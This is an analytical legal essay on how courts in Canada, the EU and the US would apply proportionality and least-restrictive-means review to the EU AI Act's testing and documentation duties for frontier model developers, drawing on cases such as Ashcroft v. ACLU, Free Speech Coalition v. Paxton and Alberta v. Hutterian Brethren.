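# Minimal impairment and proportionality review of AI rules in Canada and the European Union, compared with the United States

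## The tests, the rights and the AI duties being compared

Constitutional review of legislation is a court's power to set aside a law that limits a protected right without good enough reason. Courts in the United States, Canada and the European Union all have this power. They all ask at some point whether a milder measure would have achieved the law's aim, but some apply this test more strictly than others. The difference has started to matter for artificial intelligence because the EU now places duties directly on the developers of the most capable AI models, wherever those developers are based. No court appears to have ruled on those duties yet.

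Suppose a company challenges a law that requires it to assess and record, before releasing a model, whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. An American judge would ask whether the law affects speech or only regulates how a company makes a product. If it affects speech, the judge would ask whether it singles out speech for its content, and then perhaps whether a less restrictive measure, such as liability after an accident or testing by a government laboratory, would protect the public equally well. A Canadian judge would also start with expression, but would then look to the government for evidence that the danger is serious and that Parliament chose a reasonable way of meeting it. At the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company could rely on its freedom to conduct a business, so it might not need to argue about speech. The judges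 would still have to decide whether a lighter duty would have worked equally well.

Nobody has all the facts these judges would want, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how often AI tests miss a dangerous ability. The outcome therefore depends heavily on deference, meaning a court's readiness to accept the legislature's judgment on facts, forecasts or choice of means.

### Four steps, and the American test beside them

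The three constitutional texts treat limits on rights differently. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and contains no clause on permissible limits, so American judges have had to work out the limits themselves. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects freedom of expression in section 2(b), while section 1 allows reasonable limits that have a basis in law and that the government can justify in a free and democratic society. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on any right in that document if they have a basis in law, respect the "essence" of the right (roughly its untouchable core), are necessary and proportionate, and serve either an aim of general interest or the rights of others. The EU Charter rights most likely to come up in a dispute over AI are freedom of expression and information (Article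 11) and the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), which has no counterpart in the Canadian Charter.

Canadian and EU courts apply their clauses through proportionality review, which has four steps. First, the law needs a proper aim. Preventing mass-casualty attacks would easily qualify, while shielding local firms from foreign rivals probably would not. Second, the law must be suitable, meaning it must help achieve that aim. A testing duty whose tests could never detect a dangerous ability would fail here. Third, under necessity, which Canadian lawyers call minimal impairment, the court asks whether a milder measure could achieve the aim. Finally, in the balancing step, the court weighs what the law achieves against how much it limits the right, and a law can fail this step even if no milder measure exists.

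The nearest American equivalent is strict scrutiny, the most demanding form of First Amendment review.

| Step | Canada: the *Oakes* test | EU: Article 52(1) | United States: strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper aim | A pressing and substantial objective | An aim of general interest, or the rights of others | A compelling interest |
| Suitability | A rational connection between law and aim | The measure can help achieve the aim | No separate step, though the law must actually serve the interest |
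| Necessity | Minimal impairment: the law limits the right no more than reasonably necessary | No equally effective but less onerous measure was available | Least-restrictive-means test: the law fails if a less speech-restrictive measure would serve the aim at least as well |
| Final balancing | Benefits against the cost to the right | Benefits against the cost to the right | No separate step |

The EU and American formulas in the third row are nearly the same. The Canadian one explicitly allows some leeway with the word "reasonably". So if European judges are more lenient than American ones, the wording of the necessity step cannot fully explain it, and much of the difference must come from how much proof each court demands.

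The bottom row, by contrast, shows an extra ground on which Canadian and European judges can strike a law down. In the United States, a law that survives the search for alternatives does not face this further test. American courts also apply strict scrutiny only to some laws. Others get intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit, and a law that regulates conduct without touching speech is subject to neither.

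### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or assessing borrowers, but Chapter V places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act covers providers who place such models on the EU market even if they are established elsewhere, so a developer in San Francisco or Toronto has to comply if it wants European customers.

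The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act and postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It rewrote only one paragraph, the one on codes of practice, in this chapter (Articles 51 to 56).

The heavier duties depend on systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's examples include models that could enable chemical or biological attacks, support sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale or escape human control. Because nobody can measure such risk directly, the legislature used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations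 (ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, for example when better algorithms get more out of the same computation.

A provider can contest the presumption but bears the burden of doing so. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes clear that the model will. It may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the arguments fall short, the heavier duties apply. If the Commission designated the model itself, the provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new,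 detailed and objective reasons. Article 52 sets out no such procedure for a provider whose rebuttal failed. Both the chance to rebut and this gap would be relevant at the necessity step. A threshold based on computation will catch some harmless models, and the chance to rebut makes that easier to defend, provided the Commission sometimes accepts the arguments.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model carries systemic risk. The provider must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightholders'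 opt-outs from text and data mining. Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. This last duty most plainly makes a company speak to the public. Most of the others require documents for regulators and business customers, and confidentiality rules protect the trade secrets in what the authorities receive.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act imposes the duty to test, but only on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. Article 55 sets no deadline for testing, but in practice a provider will need to do much of it before release, because it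 would otherwise be in breach from the day the model reached the market.

The Act contains little detail on how to meet these duties, which comes instead from codes of practice under Article 56. The idea seems to go back to a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed mandatory self-regulation. Independent experts drafted the first code with input from nearly 1,000 stakeholders, and most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the Commission's note *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

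The EU AI Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. The 2026 amendment removed that power, and the Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties and publishes its view. The EU AI Act's *Article 56* still allows the Commission to lay down common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

A government lawyer defending the chapter would emphasize this flexibility, because a law that sets the result and leaves the method open looks less restrictive than one that dictates the method. A provider's lawyer could answer that providers have less choice than it seems. The Commission decides what counts as adequate, and it promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers and restrict their models.

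### Proportionality inside the Act, and its exemptions

The EU AI Act has its own proportionality language in *Recital 109*, which states that compliance should be "commensurate and proportionate to the type of model provider". Compliance requirements should take account of the provider's size, and small firms should have simpler ways to comply that are not excessively expensive. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model should have duties only for its modification. People who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes need not comply, but the recital encourages them to do so voluntarily.

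None of this settles the constitutional question, because recitals guide interpretation but do not bind as articles do. Recital 109 also compares the burden with the kind of company that carries it, whereas a court doing the final balancing would weigh the law's benefit against the loss to a right. The EU legislature does use constitutional terms in Recital 14 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus, to defend new bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It accepts that the bans interfere with expression and with business, but argues that they are closely tailored, respect the essence of both rights and are proportionate. That defence covers only the bans, so the Commission or the legislature would have to use other material to defend the model duties.

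The exemptions would be part of that material. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights (the numbers set during training) along with information on its architecture and use, need not prepare the two sets of documentation. It must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk. This limit matters for the rights claim because someone who publishes a model for anyone to study and modify has perhaps the best argument that release is a form of expression.

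Research gets broader protection. The EU AI Act's *Recital 25* excludes models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, and says that the Act should not otherwise affect research before a model reaches the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, likewise places models at the research or prototype stage outside the Act. But the boundary is less clear in practice, because the duty to notify can arise during training and Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development. It is also debatable whether the Act covers a company that runs a powerful model only on its own premises.

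### Canada has no such duty

Canada has nothing comparable in force. The federal government's main attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, 2026). The bill's measures include steps to make harmful chatbot output less likely and protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). These measures concern what a chatbot tells its users. A duty to test the underlying model for dangerous abilities is further removed from the content of any conversation, so it would probably be harder to challenge on free-expression grounds.

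On 10 November 2026, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, answered a question about frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time (Jäger 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). He mentioned bills on issues such as deepfakes and surveillance pricing, and a planned digital regulator. For frontier models specifically, he pointed to another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which works on model testing and incident reporting, and to a proposed international Technology Stability Board. He named no Canadian law that requires developers to test a model before release. Any forecast about Canada therefore concerns a law similar to Article 55 that Parliament has not passed, and must be based on how Canadian courts have treated other laws.

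### The argument to be tested

Canadian and European review is often described as more deferential than American review. Applying that description to frontier models produces an argument with four premises.

1. The duties limit a protected right. In the EU the freedom to conduct a business makes this fairly easy to show. In Canada and the United States a developer would probably have to prove that the duties reach expression.
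2. American courts would demand the least restrictive means. They would do so only under strict scrutiny, so the premise fails for any duty that they treat as a rule about conduct or review more mildly.
3. Canadian and EU courts accept a range of reasonable means. This can be true only as a tendency, because both have struck down laws that American courts might have upheld.
4. Frontier-model duties fall within that range. This is a forecast, and even if it is right, the duties would still have to survive final balancing.
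5. Therefore the duties would fare better in Canadian and EU courts than in American ones.

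## Internet filters and the American least-restrictive-means test

The best support for the premise that American courts would demand the least restrictive means comes from a ten-year dispute over online pornography. In 1998 Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), its second attempt to keep sexual material on the internet away from children. The Supreme Court had struck down the first a year earlier. COPA made it a crime to post material "harmful to minors" on the web for commercial purposes, punishable by up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine. Congress based the definition largely on the Court's test for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, but adjusted it to people under 17. The law therefore covered some material that adults have a right to see. Publishers had a defence if they checked ages, for example by asking for a credit card.

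Web publishers and civil liberties groups sued the day after COPA became law, and a federal trial court blocked it in February 1999. The Supreme Court kept the block in place by a 5–4 vote in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). Nobody disputed that protecting children was a compelling interest. The law stayed blocked because its challengers had proposed a less restrictive measure, filtering software on the family computer, and the government had not shown that filters would be less effective.

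### Comparing COPA with filters

Filters restricted less speech. As Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority, they act on the receiving computer and not on the publisher, so an adult can switch them off without giving a name or card number, and no publisher risks prison. Whether they protected children equally well was a question of fact, and the burden of proof decided the case. The challengers only had to propose a plausible alternative. The government then had to prove that the alternative was less effective, not just that it had flaws.

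The government offered little evidence against filters. The trial court had no figures on how often filters missed pornography or blocked harmless pages, and the evidence it did have favoured filters. One witness estimated that 40% of the material came from abroad, where COPA did not apply, and some minors could pass COPA's age checks with their own credit cards. A commission that Congress created in COPA scored filters at 7.4 or 6.5 for effectiveness, depending on the type, compared with 5.9 for adult identity checks and 5.5 for credit card checks.

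Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three of the four dissenters, accepted strict scrutiny but rejected this comparison. Parents could already buy filters when Congress acted, and children were still seeing pornography, so Breyer wanted to compare filters alone with filters plus age checks. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose filters would prevent 70% of children's exposure, COPA on its own 50%, and the two together 80%. COPA would fail Kennedy's comparison because filters do better and restrict less. Breyer's comparison would instead count the benefit of adding COPA to filters, which is preventing another 10 percentage points of exposure. Kennedy objected that any restriction could pass such a test. Breyer answered that he would still weigh the burden on speech, which he thought modest here because an adult could get an identification number for less than $20 a year.

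Kennedy and Breyer also disagreed about which alternatives count. The government argued that filters were not a real option because Congress could not make anyone use them. Kennedy replied that Congress could promote them through schools, libraries and industry, and he refused to assume that parents would do nothing. Breyer pointed out that filters cost about $40, missed pictures that had no words attached, blocked innocent pages and depended on parents who were often at work. Enough public money might fix much of this, but he argued that the Constitution cannot require the government to disprove "magic solutions". This is a weakness in the test, because although Kennedy confined it to "available, effective alternatives", a judge who may count a better-funded version of an existing measure as available can strike down many laws.

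Justice Antonin Scalia, the fourth dissenter, would not have applied strict scrutiny, because he thought commercial pornography of this kind was not entitled to it. The other eight justices all applied strict scrutiny but split five to three on the result.

The majority sent the case back for a full trial rather than striking COPA down for good, because the trial court's findings were five years old and the number of internet hosts had grown from about 37 million in 1998 to 233 million in 2004. According to Media Coalition, the trial began in October 2006 and the judge permanently barred enforcement in March 2007.

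The judge found that filters blocked about 95% of sexually explicit material, took ten or fifteen minutes to set up and worked on foreign sites, while no product on the market reliably verified ages online. On appeal, Judge Greenberg (2008) agreed in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey*. The government argued that Congress could use both filters and COPA, so that each backed up the other. Greenberg accepted the challengers' reply that if filters work at least as well as COPA, the government cannot prosecute people for violating it. The fact that only 54% of parents used filters did not help the government either, because many of the others trusted their children or supervised them in other ways. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2009.

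### The rule from *Playboy*

Kennedy had also written the closest precedent, *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that if a less restrictive alternative would serve the government's purpose, the legislature must use it. The case concerned "signal bleed", the stray pictures and sound that came through when cable companies scrambled sex channels imperfectly. Congress required the companies either to block the signal fully or to show those channels only at night. Most chose the night hours, even though 30% to 50% of the viewing of adult programming took place before 10 p.m.

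Another section of the same statute offered a less restrictive measure, which let any household have a channel blocked free of charge. Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked for this, and the government took that as proof that voluntary blocking did not work. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the majority offered two other explanations: few families may have known about the option, or few may have had the problem. The government had an expert's estimate that 39 million homes could be exposed, but no survey of how many actually were. Kennedy wrote that, with the evidence evenly balanced, "the tie goes to free expression".

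The law failed because of an alternative that nobody had yet tried, a better-publicised version of the existing blocking service. Under strict scrutiny, then, missing data about an alternative counts against the government, which would make a law aimed at harms that have not yet happened harder to defend.

### When courts apply strict scrutiny

Courts apply strict scrutiny mainly to content-based restrictions, which target speech because of what it communicates. A city's ban on loudspeakers broadcasting political messages is content-based, while a ban on all loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral and receives intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government's interest must be unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

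Intermediate scrutiny also applies to some laws about conduct. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The government wanted people to keep their cards whatever they thought of the war, so the effect on his protest was incidental. The line between speech and conduct is often hard to draw, because people communicate through conduct and much of business is done in words.

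Laws that touch no protected speech, including those that restrict only unprotected speech such as fraud or incitement, get only rational-basis review. A court upholds such a law if it can conceive of any facts that would make the law a rational choice, and the government need not prove those facts. This is partly because the constitutional text gives judges a special mandate to protect speech but none to protect business from regulation. American courts largely gave up close review of economic legislation in the 1930s. A developer whose speech claim fails in the United States therefore cannot fall back on an equivalent of the EU freedom to conduct a business.

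### Age checks return in Texas

The choice between these levels of scrutiny can decide a case before anyone looks at the evidence. In 2023 Texas required commercial websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Violations carried civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors accessed the material. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny, again saw filters as a less restrictive alternative, and blocked the law. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let it stand.

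In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six Supreme Court justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep minors from seeing material that is obscene for minors. He reasoned that this power includes ordinary means of enforcement, such as requiring proof of age, which states also do for alcohol, handgun licences and marriage. In his view, adults have a right to see the material, but not without proving their age, so the burden on them is incidental. Intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means, so the challengers could not win by arguing that filters were less restrictive, as COPA's challengers had. The majority also found it irrelevant that children could find similar material on sites the law did not cover, citing *TikTok v. Garland*, decided earlier that year.

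The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes the test as less stringent than the one the Court used in 2004. Thomas distinguished *Ashcroft* by saying that COPA had banned the material for adults as well as minors, and had made age checks only a defence that a publisher might have to prove at trial. He added that both sides in 2004 had agreed on strict scrutiny, and that smartphones and streaming had since changed what children could access.

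The point about trials has some force, since a publisher who checked every visitor's age could still have faced prosecution under COPA. Calling COPA a ban is less convincing, because in practice both laws pushed websites to put an age check in front of the same sort of material. Breyer had described COPA that way in 2004. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* criticises the majority for holding that burdens and bans can get different levels of scrutiny. *Playboy* had treated the difference as one of degree and applied strict scrutiny to both.

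The ruling's scope is also in doubt. AEI's *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* interprets it narrowly, because the ruling depends on material that the First Amendment protects for adults but not for children.

Thomas also avoided strict scrutiny in this case to protect the test. *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the majority saw two unwelcome outcomes if strict scrutiny applied. Either the test would endanger the age checks that shops have long carried out, or those checks would survive and the test would become less strict. The majority preferred to keep a test that laws almost always fail and apply it to fewer of them.

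### A law that survived

Laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny, however. Florida bars judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, though their committees may. The Florida Bar disciplined Lanell Williams-Yulee for mailing and posting online a letter that asked for contributions. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld the rule by a vote of 5 to 4. Chief Justice John Roberts applied strict scrutiny, although Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who supplied the fifth vote, did not join that part of his opinion.

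In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), Chief Justice Roberts found a compelling interest in public confidence in judges. According to Justia's summary, Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money was narrow enough because candidates could still discuss any issue with anyone, advertise and write thank-you notes. Florida had also "reasonably determined" that personal appeals for money create an appearance of impropriety. Roberts wrote that the law had to be narrowly tailored, but not "perfectly tailored".

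This is much more lenient than *Playboy*, where the government lost because it had not measured the harm. Florida won without measuring how much personal requests damage public trust. The word "reasonably" also brings the test closer to Canada's minimal impairment. Scalia, in dissent, accused the majority of not applying strict scrutiny as the Court normally did, according to MTSU's *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*. Justice Samuel Alito said the rule was tailored like a burlap bag.

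Even so, the case does not make other laws likely to survive. *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* (2017), in the Yale Law Journal, counts it as only the third time the Court had upheld a law under free-speech strict scrutiny. The Court had also upheld a ban on helping foreign terrorist organisations in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), even when the help was training or advice. A government defending AI rules on security grounds would no doubt cite *Holder*, because the justices deferred to official judgments about national security.

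### Should American judges balance openly?

Breyer thought cases like these called for a more open method. Concurring in *Williams-Yulee*, he wrote that he treated the tiers of scrutiny as guidelines and not as tests to apply mechanically (Breyer and Ginsburg, in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*). His dissent in *Ashcroft* took this approach. Before looking for alternatives, he asked how much protected speech COPA affected and how heavy the burden was, and he then asked whether the gain was worth it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), he used the word "proportionality" for such an inquiry. Open balancing does not always favour the government, and in *Alvarez* it led him to vote against a federal law that made it a crime to lie about military medals.

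In *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality* (2015), the Harvard constitutional scholar Vicki Jackson argued more broadly that American courts could learn from the structured questions Canadian judges ask, though she did not want them to give up categorical rules everywhere. Jamal Greene of Columbia argued in *Rights as Trumps?* (2018) that the American habit of treating rights as near-absolute turns disputes into all-or-nothing contests. If recognising a right almost guarantees that the claimant wins, a judge who wants to uphold a law has to say that the right hardly applies. Proportionality review would let the judge accept that the law limits a right and then examine the reasons for the limit.

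Defenders of fixed categories answer that balancing gives judges too much freedom when speech most needs protection. A judge who weighs an unpopular speaker's interest against public safety may undervalue the speaker. Kennedy made a version of this argument in *Playboy*, writing that if courts gave the government the benefit of the doubt, some rules that silence dissent would survive. Thomas, concurring in the same case, refused to dilute the standard to suit the government's enforcement choices. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), eight justices rejected a proposal to decide whether speech deserves protection by weighing its value against its social costs.

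The reply is persuasive for laws that target a viewpoint or an unpopular subject, because a legislator should know in advance that a ban will probably fail. It is weaker when the parties dispute which category applies. In the Texas case, three courts each applied a different level of review to the same statute, and each court's choice largely settled its outcome. The fixed categories only moved the judges' discretion to an earlier step, where judges do not have to explain how they compare the burden with the benefit.

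### Sorting the AI duties

AI duties would raise this kind of dispute about categories. The table below lists duties like those in the AI Act, as if Congress or a state had enacted them, and adds a content rule for contrast. The middle column is a forecast.

| Duty | Plausible American review | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the model and its hardware | Rational basis | Very little, since the duty restricts no one's expression |
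| Test for dangerous abilities and keep records | Rational basis | Intermediate scrutiny if the duty holds up a release that counts as expression |
| Hold back a model's weights until the developer has reduced a risk | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny if the risk lies in the ideas the model conveys |
| Publish a summary of training content | Separate, often milder rules for compelled commercial disclosure | Stricter review if the summary goes beyond uncontroversial facts |
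| Make a model refuse lawful answers on a named subject | Strict scrutiny | Milder review if courts do not treat the answers as protected speech |

Testing requirements are the hardest of these to classify. A developer could argue that a required test for biological weapons knowledge is content-based because it singles out a subject. The government would answer that it cares about what people can do with the model, not the opinions the model expresses. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) supports the government. In that case, a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny to an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Model weights are even further from ordinary speech than that code, since no one can read them for an argument or an idea.

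*Paxton* would give the government only limited help. It confirms that a law can burden protected speech incidentally without facing strict scrutiny, but Justice Thomas relied on a long tradition of age checks, and there is no comparable tradition of testing AI models before release.

The level of scrutiny that applies to the duty to reduce risks could depend on how regulators enforce it. If they accept better security or limits on who can use a model, a developer will struggle to show that the duty restricts speech based on its content. If they forbid the model to discuss certain lawful topics, the developer has a much stronger claim to strict scrutiny, under which the government would have to prove that measures such as access controls would work less well.

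## Driver's licence photographs and the Canadian minimal-impairment step

A Canadian challenge to a testing duty is more likely than an American one to reach the stage where the court compares alternatives. The Supreme Court of Canada defines expression under section 2(b) of the Charter broadly enough to cover any attempt to convey meaning, as Bredt and Pessione (2013) point out in *The Death of Oakes*. Most disputes about expression therefore depend on whether the government can justify the limit under section 1.

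### What counts as a limit on expression

The definition comes from *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), a case about advertising to children. The Court said that even parking a car could count as expression if the driver did it to protest a parking rule. Violence does not qualify, but a commercial motive does not disqualify an activity. In 2025 an Alberta judge accepted that Clearview AI's collection of online photographs for facial recognition was part of an expressive activity.

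Under *Irwin Toy*, if a law aims to control what people say, the challenger has shown a limit on expression. If the law affects expression only as a side effect, the challenger must also show that the expression serves the search for truth, participation in social and political decisions, or individual self-fulfilment. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities aims at what people could do with a model, so a developer would probably have to show this too. Publishing the model's weights would make that easier.

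A developer that could not show a limit on expression would have few other arguments under the Charter. The Charter contains no right to conduct a business or to own property, and in *Irwin Toy* the Court refused to let a corporation rely on section 7, which protects life, liberty and security of the person.

### From "as little as possible" to a range of alternatives

Once a court finds that a law limits a right, the government must justify the limit on the balance of probabilities. The steps for doing so come from *R. v. Oakes* (1986), in which the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a rule that presumed anyone caught with a narcotic intended to traffic in it unless they proved otherwise. Chief Justice Brian Dickson wrote that a law must impair a right "as little as possible".

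That sounds like the American least-restrictive-means test, but the phrase did not affect the result. The presumption had already failed the rational connection step, because possession of a small amount of a drug does not show an intention to sell it. The constitutional scholar Sujit Choudhry adds in *So What is the Real Legacy of Oakes?* (2006) that the parties had said very little about section 1. No government had tried to produce the "cogent and persuasive" evidence that Dickson now required.

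Less than ten months later, Dickson softened the wording in *R. v. Edwards Books and Art* (1986). The case concerned an Ontario law that made most shops close on Sundays, which disadvantaged shopkeepers who already closed on Saturdays for religious reasons. He now asked whether the law limited their freedom "as little as is reasonably possible". Dickson considered giving employees a right to refuse Sunday work, but thought employers would pressure them not to use it. He also considered exempting every shopkeeper with a sincere religious objection. That would have left those shops' employees with little choice but to work on Sundays, and required officials to examine people's beliefs. He upheld the law, and warned against letting better-off people use the Charter to undo laws that protect the less advantaged.

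In *Irwin Toy*, the Court then explained when judges should show this kind of deference. Quebec had banned advertising aimed at children under 13. According to Choudhry, the evidence clearly showed that children aged two to six could not tell fact from fiction, but experts disagreed about the age, between seven and 13, at which children learn to recognise that an advertisement is meant to persuade them. The Court upheld the ban because Quebec had a reasonable basis for choosing 13. The same reasoning would help a Canadian government defend a computing threshold like the one in the AI Act, because experts also disagree about where to set that threshold.

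The Court gave Quebec this leeway because the legislature was mediating between the interests of different groups. It said it would be stricter where the state acts as the "singular antagonist" of an individual, as in a criminal prosecution. But criminal laws also protect one group from another, and the Court soon deferred to Parliament in some criminal cases. By 1998 it had stopped treating the two kinds of law as separate categories, though the difference still counts as one factor among several. A regulatory duty that protects the public and carries fines would probably attract more deference than a criminal ban with prison terms.

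Even when the Court deferred to a government, it required some evidence, though divided expert evidence was enough in *Irwin Toy*. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Court accepted that protecting the French language was an important aim but struck down a rule that commercial signs use only French, because Quebec had offered no evidence that it needed to exclude other languages.

Justice Beverley McLachlin combined these ideas in *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1995), which struck down restrictions on tobacco advertising. She wrote that a law passes if it falls "within a range of reasonable alternatives", even if a judge can think of one that fits better. But it may fail if the government does not explain why it did not choose a significantly less intrusive and equally effective measure. American strict scrutiny also requires the government to respond to a proposed alternative, and the Canadian test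 differs mainly in how much uncertainty it allows in that response.

### The Hutterites and the photo database

The leading modern case on the minimal-impairment step concerns the Wilson Colony in Alberta, a farming community of Hutterites, Christians who live and hold property communally. Its members believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to willingly have their photographs taken. Alberta began putting photographs on driver's licences in 1974 but exempted religious objectors until 2003. When it ended the exemption, 453 people held licences without photographs, about 250 of them Hutterites.

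Alberta wanted every driver's photograph in a new facial recognition database. The software would check whether a person renewing a licence matched the earlier photograph, and whether a new applicant already had a licence under another name. Neither check would work for a licence without a photograph.

The province offered two compromises. The licence could carry a photograph but stay in a sealed envelope, or it could carry no photograph as long as the database held one. The colony rejected both because its members would still have to be photographed. It proposed a licence without a photograph, stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes".

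Two Alberta courts sided with the colony, but the Supreme Court of Canada reversed them by four votes to three in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). McLachlin, by then Chief Justice, wrote for the majority that the stamp would not protect the licensing system. It might deter a thief who had stolen the card, but a criminal could still take over the holder's identity and produce a forged document, and officials would have no photograph to check it against. The colony answered that few people would ask for an exemption, so the added risk would be small. McLachlin replied that the colony was conceding some added risk, so its argument did not help it at the minimal-impairment step.

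Justice Rosalie Abella, dissenting, thought the rule had almost no benefit. More than 700,000 Albertans had no driver's licence and so were not in the database, which made it hard to see 250 more missing faces as a serious threat. The province had no evidence that the exemption had caused any harm in 29 years. Its witness admitted that the software could not determine for certain whether two pictures showed the same person, so an investigator still had to compare them by eye.

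McLachlin answered that Abella was measuring the rule against the wrong aim. Alberta wanted only to keep its licensing system secure, not to end all identity theft, so people outside that system were irrelevant. Otherwise, she argued, the province would have to photograph everyone before it could rely on security to photograph drivers. This is a fair answer to the argument about the 700,000 people without licences, but it does not explain why 29 years of exemptions had produced no known fraud.

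### Why an alternative need not work equally well

McLachlin also clarified that an alternative must achieve the law's aim "in a real and substantial manner", but not necessarily to exactly the same extent as the law. If an alternative had to match the law exactly, she explained, a government could define its aim so precisely that only its own law would satisfy it.

Suppose a law prevents 100 frauds a year and a milder measure would prevent 95. If an alternative must work at least as well as the law, as in the EU's necessity test and the American least-restrictive-means test, the milder measure does not qualify and the law passes this step. Under the Canadian test, a judge could find that preventing 95 frauds is a real and substantial achievement, and strike the law down. The government therefore has to rule out more alternatives in Canada, at least on paper, although Canadian courts give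 governments more leeway on disputed facts.

The majority, however, made little use of its own rule. It described Alberta's aim as minimising the risk of identity theft through licences, and stressed that only a universal photo requirement would reduce that risk as much as possible. When a court describes the aim this way, any alternative that leaves slightly more risk looks like a failure. Justice Louis LeBel, in a dissent joined by Justice Morris Fish, pointed out the inconsistency and argued that a court should also ask how fully the government needs to achieve its aim, because "Absolute safety is probably impossible in a democratic society."

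LeBel's dissent relied on *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007), which concerned a system for detaining non-citizens on security grounds using secret evidence. The Court had accepted that Canada needed to protect its intelligence sources, but found that other measures could protect them sufficiently while treating the detainee more fairly. LeBel thought a few hundred licences without photographs were a similarly tolerable loss.

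I would not carry that comparison over to every security measure.

A fraudster needs only one licence without a photograph, and the majority worried that nobody could say how many people would eventually claim the exemption. A government defending AI rules could similarly argue that a single untested model might cause a catastrophe. That argument's strength would depend on evidence that the exempted models could be dangerous.

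In other cases, important laws have failed the Canadian test. In *Carter v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously struck down the complete criminal ban on assisted dying because the trial judge had found, partly from the experience of other countries, that careful safeguards could protect vulnerable people. The US Supreme Court had upheld a similar ban in *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997). It found no fundamental right to assistance in dying, so it asked only whether the ban was rational. Neither case was about expression, but they show that a claimant can do better in Canada than in the United States when American courts apply their mildest review.

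### Moving the decision to final balancing

The Hutterite case also changed the stage at which judges are supposed to weigh competing interests. McLachlin wrote that if no alternative would achieve the government's aim, a court should say so and go on to final balancing, rather than reduce the aim to make an alternative look adequate.

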